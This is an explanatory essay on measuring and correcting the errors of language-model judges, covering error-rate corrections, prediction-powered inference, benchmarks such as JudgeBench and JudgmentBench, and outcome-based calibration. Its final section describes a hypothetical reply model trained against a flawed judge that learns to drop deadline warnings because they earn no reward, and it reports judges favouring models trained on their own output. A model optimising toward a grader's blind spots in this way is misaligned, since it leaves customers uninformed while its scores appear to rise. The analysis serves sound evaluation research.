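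Without an adjustment, the average of a judge's scores can be badly misleading. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The judge answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, but its verdicts ranked the models very differently from the key. A model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so a better model can get a lower score.

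### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge passes 66 per cent of 10,000 new answers. The developer also has 200 older answers that people have labelled, approving 100 and rejecting 100. The judge passes 90 of the answers people approved and rejects 70 of the other 100.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the share of new answers that people would approve. The judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of approved answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of rejected answers that it rejects. The judge passes some answers that people would approve and some that they would reject, so its overall pass rate is

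$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.66 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.36}{0.60} = 0.60.$$

We can check this by counting. If people would approve 6,000 of the 10,000 answers, the judge passes 5,400 of those and 1,200 of the other 4,000, for a total of 6,600.

This judge's pass rate is too high when people would approve less than 75 per cent of the answers, and too low when they would approve more. It also understates the differences between models, since a 10-point difference in human approval changes the pass rate by only 6 points.

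The 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected share is about 0.52 to 0.69. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so running the judge on another million answers would hardly narrow the interval. In simulations with the same error rates, Lee and colleagues found that intervals based on the raw pass rate almost always missed the true share, while the corrected ones contained it about 95 per cent of the time. They also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

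The judge may not even be worth using. If people had labelled 200 of the new answers, chosen at random, the developer could have ignored the judge and obtained an interval from about 0.53 to 0.67. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this. For a judge with the same accuracy $q$ on approved and rejected answers, and plenty of data, it does better when

$$\theta(1-\theta) > \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

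If a judge is 90 per cent accurate, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone when people would approve between 17 and 83 per cent of the answers. If the judge is less than about 85 per cent accurate, the corrected estimate is never more precise.

### When people also make mistakes

Lee and colleagues define an answer's true label as the one people give it, but people can approve wrong answers. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are correct, and people approve 95 per cent of the correct ones and 25 per cent of the wrong ones.

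| | Answers | People would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Unsound | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 |

The human approval rate is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.60$. The correction therefore lowers the judge's 0.66 to 0.60, but the sound share is 0.50. The confidence interval already excludes 0.50, and more labels would only narrow it around 0.60.

The correction can also make an accurate pass rate wrong. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 answers are sound and a judge passes exactly those, so its pass rate of 0.50 is correct. The judge passes 4,750 of the 6,000 answers that people approve (a sensitivity of about 0.79) and rejects 3,750 of the 4,000 that they reject (a specificity of about 0.94). Applying the formula with these rates changes 0.50 to 0.60, because it treats every disagreement with people as the judge's error.

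The correction recovers the verdicts of whoever supplied the labels, which can be a person or another model. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes how to use a small set of trusted "oracle" labels to estimate how often one model's answers beat another's. In the public dataset that Sood analysed, the judge was GPT-4.1-nano and the oracle labels came from GPT-5. A correction fitted to that data estimates how often GPT-5 would prefer each model's answers, including any cases where GPT-5 prefers the wrong answer.

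### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't use separate error rates. The developer has people label a random sample of the new answers, then adds the average difference between labels and verdicts to the judge's average on the rest. If $h$ is a human label and $g$ a judge's verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j),$$

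where the first sum covers the $N$ answers without human labels and the second covers the $n$ answers with them. Suppose people approve 118 of 200 sampled answers and the judge passes 130 of the same 200. The average difference is $-12/200 = -0.06$, so the judge's 0.66 becomes 0.60.

This also works for scores out of ten. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

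Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with a random sample of labels and plenty of data, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction for sensitivity and specificity. For the judge in the example, with 200 random labels and 10,000 further verdicts, the approximate 95 per cent margins of error are:

| Method | Margin of error |
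|---|---|
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±0.09 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.06 |
| PPI++ | ±0.05 |

Prediction-powered inference requires a sample that resembles the new answers. In the older sample of 100 approved and 100 rejected answers, people approved 50 per cent and the judge passed 60 per cent. Subtracting that 10-point difference would lower the judge's score on the new answers from 0.66 to 0.56. The correction for sensitivity and specificity still gives 0.60, because the two error rates don't depend on the share of approved answers in the sample. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason.

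### How many labels a judge can save

With PPI++, the 200 labels in the example are about as informative as 320 labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that there is a limit to this gain. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.385, so the limit is 1.63 no matter how many answers the judge grades. For pass-or-fail verdicts, no other unbiased method that uses the same randomly sampled data can exceed this limit.

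Their best-known result is that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 94 per cent of the time. The judge is then wrong on more questions (6 per cent) than the model is (5 per cent), so its verdicts are a poor guide to where the model failed.

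The comparison makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Checking a completed sudoku, for instance, is much easier than solving it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found gains below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge state probabilities instead of a plain pass or fail helped a little, and the gain then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, but the bound depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it doesn't weaken as both improve.

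A developer may still save far more than half of her labels by reusing them across models, because the bound applies to one model at a time and assumes no knowledge of how the judge performed on others. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on twenty models, she can measure both once and correct all twenty pass rates.

### Reusing error rates on another model

The correction can make comparisons less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose people would also approve 60 per cent of a second model's answers, but its bad answers are more fluent, so the judge rejects only 50 per cent of them instead of 70. Its pass rate is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. Correcting this with the first model's error rates gives 0.73. The two models are equally good, but their corrected scores differ by 13 points, compared with 8 points for their raw pass rates.

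Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The study measures a judge's quality by

$$J = q_0 + q_1 - 1,$$

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. $J$ is also the denominator of the correction, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics the figures were 0.40 and 0.52, a gap that could be due to chance. In one comparison, reusing error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

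Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before reusing any error rates. This is good advice, but it requires new labels for every model, so the developer saves less labeling. The developer could also measure separate error rates for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, as Lee and colleagues suggest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a similar option. This works only if the developer has thought of the feature that affects the judge.

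### A shared preference score

The methods so far correct an average. The statistical model in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* also corrects the judge's score for each answer. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $Z^h$ for how much people like it, and that human ratings depend on this score and some chance. The judge's own hidden score is

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^{\top} X,$$

where $X$ lists features of the answer, such as its length or tone. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the judge's score responds to human preference, and $\gamma$ measures how much each feature moves the judge's score away from people's.

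To fit the model, researchers first estimate the judge's probability of giving each possible rating, either from the language model's next-word probabilities or by running it many times. They convert those probabilities into $Z^l$, then use the human labels to find the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predict people's ratings from the judge's score and the features.

Suppose the ratings are pass or fail, $\beta$ is 1, and every 100 words add 0.5 to the judge's score. A 300-word answer that the judge scores at 2.0 then gets a corrected score of $2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5$. If a score of zero means an even chance of approval, the predicted chance of approval falls from 88 to 62 per cent. In tests with six judges and two datasets, such corrections brought the judges' ratings closer to people's.

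The model depends on three assumptions. The first is that one score per answer is enough, although people may want different things from the same answer. The second is that the researchers have listed the features that separate the judge from people. A feature they leave out, such as flattery, may go uncorrected. The third is that human preference is the standard. If people and the judge favour long answers equally, $\gamma$ for length is zero and the correction does not change that preference. The paper accepts this, saying that anyone who wants judges to match people should make corrections relative to human preferences, "not in absolute terms".

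Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that, without human labels, a judge's preference for length can't be estimated from its own comparisons unless a further assumption is made. If a judge picks a long and a short answer equally often, the two may be equally good, or the short one may be better and a preference for length may cancel out its advantage. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more comparisons doesn't show which is correct. Researchers usually choose between them by assuming that quality is unrelated to length. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this improved rankings when the assumption was roughly true and made them worse when longer answers were better.

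Human labels can show which answer people prefer, but not whether they prefer it partly for its length. Xu and colleagues also propose presenting the same content at two lengths, which separates the effect of length from that of quality if the rewriting leaves the quality unchanged.

### What a better approval rate is good for

Given enough labels, these methods estimate the share of answers that people would approve, with an accurate margin of error. Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of those under evaluation. The correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires both rates to be the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. A new model, a new kind of question or an update to the judge can violate either condition, so developers need to keep labelling some new answers.

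A company that wants to know only how many answers its customers would accept needs the approval rate of 0.60, provided the labels come from those customers. The approval rate can also show which of two models gives more sound answers, provided people make errors at the same rates on both. In the example, each 10-point increase in the percentage of sound answers then raises approval by 7 points. But if a second model is more persuasive and people approve 40 per cent of its unsound answers, it can get 65 per cent approval even though only 45 per cent of its answers are sound.

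A good estimate of human approval is also a step towards estimating soundness. Suppose an audit establishes that people approve 95 per cent of sound answers and reject 75 per cent of unsound ones. The developer can then apply the same formula again, this time to people's errors:

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.75 - 1}{0.75 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.50.$$

If she had started from the judge's uncorrected figure of 0.66, she would have got 0.59. The auditors need a way to identify sound answers other than asking the same people whether they approve of them.

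## Tests that do not rest on the same labels

Auditors can sometimes check whether an answer is sound without collecting anyone's preferences. They can compare a multiple-choice answer with a key, run a program's tests, or recalculate how much paint a room needs. When an answer cannot be checked in these ways, researchers can deliberately produce answers of different quality, track what happens after someone uses an answer, compare dissimilar measurements, or test whether a judge contradicts itself. None of these methods requires the labels used to fit the judge, but each depends on a judgement from another source.

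### Pairs with one correct answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test of judges, from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked its answers against the answer key. For each question it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, producing 350 pairs. The same model wrote both answers, so a judge gets little help from differences in style.

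Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order. Tan and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right answer at least once and never picked the wrong one. GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent with a simple prompt, which they describe as no better than random guessing. That description is a little harsh, because a judge that chose at random each time would be right in both orders for only 25 per cent of pairs, and a judge that always picked the first answer would score zero. A judge could reach 50 per cent by picking the right answer in both orders for a third of the pairs and choosing at random for the rest.

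The same rule makes reward models look better than they are. One small reward model scored 62.3 per cent, while the language model it was built on scored 40.9 per cent as a judge. But a reward model rates each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change which one it ranks higher, and it would get 50 per cent by guessing at random.

Judges have improved a great deal since then. The best judge in the original study, o3-mini, scored 80.9 per cent, and Norman and colleagues later found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6 per cent. The initial scores in *JudgeProfile* (2026) include 93.5 per cent for Kimi-K3 and 71.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These percentages are consistent with a set of 154 pairs, the size of the knowledge category, rather than the full 350, so they aren't comparable with the earlier totals. But they suggest that strong models can still differ widely as judges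 of correctness.

With a key, researchers can also investigate why judges fail. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions themselves:

| Model | Answers the question correctly | Picks the correct answer as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The overall figures are close, but results differ greatly between subjects. Claude solved 88.1 per cent of the programming problems but picked the correct program only 64.3 per cent of the time. In mathematics, GPT-4o was much better at picking the correct answer (75.0 per cent) than at finding it (58.9 per cent).

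*No Free Labels* (2025) also found that a judge's verdicts on correctness depend heavily on whether it can answer the question itself. Part of the evidence comes from 160 new business and finance questions with reference answers written by experts. Before collecting any labels, a developer can have the judge answer a sample of questions with known answers. If it gets most of them wrong, she has good reason to distrust its verdicts on similar questions.

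Judges also seem to have particular trouble recognising their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3 to 44.8 per cent. Other models also did worse on these pairs, so part of the fall is due to their difficulty, but GPT-4o's score fell by less than three points.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A test with an answer key still needs someone to write the key and decide whether each answer matches it. Tan and colleagues found that their software had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so they had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too and removed those on which it disagreed with the software. A language model therefore helped decide which answers went into a test of language models. *No Free Labels* had to correct some of MT-Bench's reference answers by hand before using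 them.

Answer keys are more likely to contain mistakes when the task is complicated. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied spreadsheet tasks in which a program compares the cells of a finished spreadsheet with those of a reference solution. The median task has 142 cells to check and 6,374 others that should stay the same. They used the program to test two rubrics applied by the same judge. The judge passed 42.6 per cent of the 312 wrong spreadsheets when using a rubric that a model had written from the task and the original spreadsheet, and 29.5 per cent when using one developed from an attempted solution.

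This comparison isn't fully independent, because the model that wrote the second rubric also received the changes needed to turn the original spreadsheet into the reference solution. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that their result measures the whole procedure, including this advantage.

They also found errors in the reference solutions. In one version of the method, a model revised the rubrics after comparing attempts by three models. Language models then reviewed 19 of the revised rubrics and concluded that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of those tasks. The attempts had exposed a problem in these tasks, so the proportion can't be generalized to all the reference solutions. The reviewers also thought that four of the revisions had made the rubric worse. One kind of bad revision accepted a mistake that all three models had made, so agreement among the models didn't prove that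 an answer was correct.

People can settle a dispute about a spreadsheet by recalculating the cell, without first deciding whether the automated judge or the person who wrote the answer key has better judgement. A dispute about a legal memo is much harder to settle without deciding whose judgement to trust, because lawyers may disagree about what would make the memo better.

### Legal work of three intended qualities

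Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had no answer key for *JudgmentBench*, so they built quality differences into the answers. They took 30 legal tasks from a private collection, such as drafting a client email about a merger or questions for prospective jurors. For each task, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were *excellent*, *good* or *intermediate* in six respects: depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, nuance, and willingness to take a position. It wrote 50 versions at each level.

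The researchers then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer judged three answers, one from each level, using one of two methods. Under the rubric method, the lawyer scored each answer against criteria that other legal experts had written. Under *comparative judgement*, the lawyer chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

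| | Comparative judgement | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation uses all the lawyers' judgements on a task. It is 1 if the combined judgements put the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 if they swap two neighbouring levels, and −1 if they reverse the order. In the second row, guessing would give 50 per cent, and rubric ties count as half.

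Comparative judgement looks almost perfect in the first row and fairly weak in the second because combining many judgements removes a lot of noise. The 0.908 therefore describes the performance of a panel rather than a single lawyer. Each pair of levels in each task received about 17 choices. If each choice has a 66.9 per cent chance of matching the intended order, independently of the others, the majority of 17 will match it about 93 per cent of the time.

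Combining more rubric scores wouldn't help as much, because the scores barely follow the intended order. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. They examined five of the rubrics closely and found that 80 per cent of the criteria concerned one of the six qualities being varied, mostly completeness. A rubric that checks whether a memo mentions the right clauses may give two memos the same score even if one analyses the clauses far better. The researchers acknowledge that other rubrics might do better.

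Neither the rubric scores nor the lawyers' choices define the intended order, which avoids one kind of circularity. But the order still depends on judgement, because a lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of producing the differences and decided that this one resembled the variation in junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 then compared some of the answers, preferring excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. This check used comparative judgement, the method that later did better. The researchers did not use some alternatives on which the model agreed with the intended order up to 90 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the differences that were easiest to detect. But the check would have missed any difference that shows up only in a rubric.

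Lawyers with four to seven years of practice matched the intended order in 74.3 per cent of their choices, while those with 20 years or more, the lowest-scoring group, did so in only 55.7 per cent. The most experienced lawyers may be the worst judges, or they may value something that the prompts didn't vary, such as getting to the point. We can't use the intended order to decide between these explanations, because the disagreement is about whether that order is right.

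### Making the weaker answer longer

The instructions to Claude affected length as well as quality. The excellent answer was typically twice as long as the intermediate one, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would have been right in 99.3 per cent of the lawyers' comparisons. The lawyers themselves scored 66.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.0 per cent on the same kind of comparison.

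Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up to find out how much length mattered. They kept the excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 pairs again in this form. They chose the excellent answer 43.7 per cent of the time, down from 70.3 per cent in the original pairs.

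To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the other differences between the answers have the same effect as before. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = 0.133$, which leaves $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for $0.133/0.203$, or about 66 per cent, of the original advantage above chance. The estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 44 to 94 per cent.

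The 66 per cent isn't necessarily bias. Lawyers may prefer a longer memo because it covers more cases, and the rewritten memos may have gained useful analysis along with the extra words. In that case, some of the estimated length effect is due to quality. Padding could also have made the rewritten memos worse, which would hide part of the lawyers' preference for length.

Under the same assumptions, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0 per cent of the time if both answers were equally long. That is close to the 54.2 per cent for rubrics in the main study. The figures cover different pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too, so this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. But it weakens the large advantage of comparative judgement as evidence that lawyers recognise quality better that way.

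A developer can avoid much of this problem by changing one thing in a reply at a time. The shop could replace its reply's deadline warning with an equally long sentence about the weather. A judge that prefers the edited reply has failed, and the shop can show this from its returns policy. But small edits test only the faults that somebody thought of, and they don't show how a judge weighs a missing deadline against an unkind tone.

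### What happens after someone uses the answer

Developers can also judge an answer by its results. The shop's ledger records who got a refund, but customers who received different replies may also have had different problems. To rule this out, the shop could choose replies at random. Suppose 500 customers with little time left get reply A, and another 500 get reply B. If 390 of the first group and 450 of the second get refunds, the gap is much too large to be luck, and the reply is the only systematic difference between the groups. The shop still has to decide that refunds matter more than, say, how customers feel about it.

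Many results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues considered measuring the quality of legal briefs by court decisions, but rejected the idea because a strong brief can lose when the facts of the case are bad. An automated judge that predicted the winners well might be measuring the strength of the cases more than the quality of the legal writing.

Software teams have more outcomes to work with. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used records from Meta to calibrate judges of code written by AI agents. It compares a judge's verdicts with what happened to each code change, and a language model uses the disagreements to rewrite the judge's prompt. After up to five rounds, the researchers choose the prompt that does best on separate data.

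They first used software tests as the outcome. On 85 new tasks, including 13 failures, calibration raised the judge's agreement with the tests from 0.36 to 0.60 on Scott's $\pi$, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The judge had no access to the tests, but it could compare the agent's code with a version that engineers had already accepted.

Without that accepted version, most of the failures were very hard to detect. Two teams of engineers reviewed 56 code changes, spending about five minutes on each. Of these changes, 25 had failed the tests for reasons that a language model could not find in the code, even when told about the failure. One team did not identify 23 of the 25 as incorrect, and the other missed 22. If the developers had used these verdicts as labels, they would have rewarded a judge for missing the same faults. The tests caught the faults because they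 ran the code instead of relying on how it looked.

Most of an agent's changes have no such test, so Shahidi and colleagues also used a much noisier sign of quality, whether a team merged the change into its code or abandoned it. Teams abandon good code because someone else has already solved the problem or because the project has changed direction. Sometimes a program closes a change because nobody has touched it for a while.

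To remove some of the noise, a second language model, called the *teacher*, reads each change and its outcome, and discards the example if it can't explain the outcome from the change. The teacher discarded 60 per cent of the changes abandoned after review, 32 per cent of those abandoned as drafts, and 5.5 per cent of those merged. Reviewers' comments partly support its choices. Among changes abandoned after review for a stated reason, the comments mentioned a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 the teacher kept, but only 14 of the 38 it discarded.

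The teacher was much worse at spotting bad code recorded as good. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the outcomes at random, the teacher kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes now labelled as merged. The share of wrong labels fell only from 24.9 to 20.4 per cent. The teacher would probably also keep merged code that contains a hidden fault. A decision to merge is a reviewer's approval, and although the reviewer has more at stake than a hired rater, she can still overlook the same faults every time.

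An outcome also stops being independent once the judge can influence it. If engineers abandon a change because the judge rejected it, the judge will appear to have been right. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this and found that 36 of the 43 recent changes in their evaluation dated from before the team used the judge's verdicts. The improvement remained when they looked only at those 36.

Calibration on outcomes can also go out of date. On 17 recent changes that the researchers hadn't used for training or choosing the prompt, the new judge's agreement with the outcomes was 0.51, up from 0.16 for the old one. With so few changes, the interval for the gain starts at zero. On 16 older changes, mostly from a previous version of the agent's workflow, agreement fell from 0.50 to −0.02.

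### Comparing several qualities and several methods

When no single check is good enough, researchers can look for agreement between different methods. The classic way to do this is to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare all the correlations, as the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959).

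Suppose the shop wants to measure whether its replies are complete and whether they are warm. A judge scores a sample of replies on both. Once each case is closed, the shop also asks the customer whether the reply told her everything she needed and whether it was friendly. These are invented results:

| | Judge: complete | Judge: warm | Customers: complete | Customers: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
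| Judge: complete | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: warm | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Customers: complete | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Customers: warm | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The figures in brackets are the reliabilities of the four measures. Two measures of the same quality by different methods should correlate fairly highly, which Campbell and Fiske call *convergent validation*. Here the correlations are 0.55 for warmth and 0.30 for completeness.

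Those correlations should also be higher than the ones between different qualities, even when the same method measures both. This is *discriminant validation*, and the judge fails it. Its completeness score correlates at 0.75 with its own warmth score but at only 0.30 with the customers' view of completeness. The judge may be scoring friendly replies as complete, or giving both scores from one general impression. Having it score every reply several times wouldn't help much, because it is already consistent, but a developer who looked only at the 0.30 might try this, thinking the judge was merely imprecise.

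A similar pattern appeared in the study of school essays by Huynh and colleagues, where GPT-4o's scores under two rubrics were more alike than people's scores were. A developer can look for this pattern in any rubric with several criteria, although two qualities may really go together. Good replies might tend to be both complete and warm, so the customers' own correlation of 0.35 is a useful comparison.

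This method works only if the measurements have different faults. If long replies seem more complete to both customers and the judge, length will raise the correlation between their ratings. The legal study may be an example. The rankings from GPT-5.4-mini's comparisons matched the lawyers' rankings more closely than GPT-5.4's did, with mean rank correlations of 0.611 and 0.375. But GPT-5.4-mini's choices were also the easiest to predict from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from those features scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini's choices, 0.67 for the lawyers' and 0.57 for GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4-mini may have agreed with the lawyers partly because both responded to how the answers looked.

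An evaluator could deliberately vary the conditions, as Regnault did with his thermometers, by comparing a judge with a fact-checker who sees only a list of the claims in each answer, without the original wording or layout. A confident tone or neat headings couldn't influence the fact-checker, so they couldn't explain why the two agree. Length still might, because longer answers may contain more true claims.

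### Checking whether a judge contradicts itself

Some tests need no labels or outcomes. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They calculated two scores. The first is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. A judge that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A can't have a perfect score on the second, even if the order of the answers never affects its verdicts.

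When one model had written all six answers, making them harder to separate, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep their preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. This is real evidence against a judge. If it picks A in one order and B in the other, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, whatever the right answer is. A judge that does this on a share $i$ of pairs can therefore be right in at most

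$$1 - \frac{i}{2}$$

of its verdicts. With $i = 0.25$, the limit is 87.5 per cent. How much the errors matter depends on the answers, since a judge that wavers between two nearly equal answers does little harm.

Consistency sets no similar *lower* limit on accuracy. A judge that is always right and one that always gives the opposite verdict are both perfectly consistent, and both produce a coherent ranking, even though the second is wrong on every pair. The judge that always picks the longer answer would also get a perfect consistency score, provided no two answers were equally long. Better consistency tests can't solve this, because reversing every verdict doesn't change how consistent the verdicts are with each other.

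Feng and colleagues argue that their scores also indicate accuracy. Across 13 models, the scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two established benchmarks. But one of those benchmarks relies on human labels, so part of the evidence for the label-free test still depends on them. The models also varied a lot in ability, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency is therefore useful for roughly ranking general-purpose models, but these correlations don't show that making a particular judge more consistent will make it more accurate.

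For example, the researchers reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16.1 per cent by having judges write a rubric before comparing the answers. This is welcome if the rubrics are sound, but a rubric with the single criterion "the longer answer is better" would probably reduce contradictions even more.

Feng and colleagues also tested people, who contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs in the harder tasks, and they conclude that human labels may not be a reliable standard. That's a fair warning, but inconsistency in either people or models proves only that some of their verdicts are wrong. The other judge's verdicts may be no better.

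Comparing judges with one another also needs no labels. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used such comparisons to choose a judge for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They wanted a judge that could run on local computers, so they checked whether three local models agreed with two commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. They also checked for missing scores and for judges that favoured answers from their own model family.

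The screening found faults that average scores had hidden. One coaching model had produced answers that broke off early, and one commercial judge reported invented facts where no other judge did. Neither discovery needed a dental expert. But the rule for keeping a judge is lenient, because a local judge passes on a measure if the data don't show a clear difference in agreement. With a small enough sample, almost any judge would pass. DeShong and colleagues say that failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none.

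The researchers also say that the screening can't establish accuracy, since judges can agree with each other while sharing a bias. The coaching scenarios and reference answers came from Claude, and no expert had checked them, so a clinical mistake in those answers could pass every stage of the screening. The researchers propose having dental hygiene experts grade the coach's answers without seeing the judges' scores, but they haven't done this yet. These grades would be independent of the judges, but experts who learned the same outdated advice could still approve the same bad answer.

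## Judges that train the systems they grade

A judge that only grades answers leaves them as they are. Once its scores decide what a model learns to write, its errors change the answers too. In the refund case, this could happen in five steps:

1. The developer fits a judge to labels from raters who mostly overlook deadlines.
2. He trains the reply model to get high scores from that judge. A deadline warning takes up words and earns nothing, so the model gradually stops including one.
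3. He grades the new model with the same judge and finds that its score has risen.
4. Raters compare pairs of new replies. Neither reply mentions the deadline, so even a rater who would have valued a warning can't choose one.
5. He refits the judge to these labels and starts again.

The second set of labels contains less information than the first, because one of the three original raters picked the reply with the warning, but later raters never see such a reply.

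### A search engine that contains its own judge

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of circularity in search. They used data from a 2024 research competition in which human assessors and Umbrela, an automated judge, graded how relevant passages were to a query. The competition scored each search system from 0 to 1 by how close its ranking came to the best possible order. Among the top 60 systems, the human grades and Umbrela's grades put only 8 per cent of pairs in a different order.

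Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades. This improved the results according to the human assessors, so it makes sense to build such a judge into a search engine. But when Umbrela also graded the re-sorted results, its grades disagreed with the human ones on 18 per cent of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

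This is an extreme case, because the researchers sorted the results by the same grades they then used for scoring. Some of the extra disagreement may also arise because re-sorting makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank. But one system in the competition already contained a language model judge, and it scored 0.81 on Umbrela's grades and 0.63 on human grades.

### Judges that favour their students

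A judge may also favour a system trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting models against one another.

The *preference leakage score* measures how much two judges favour their own students. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives the same student 40 per cent, GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above their average of 50. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges, each measured on its own student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6 per cent with Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen students. If the average win rate is 50 per cent, a score of 23.6 corresponds to win rates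 of about 62 and 38 per cent.

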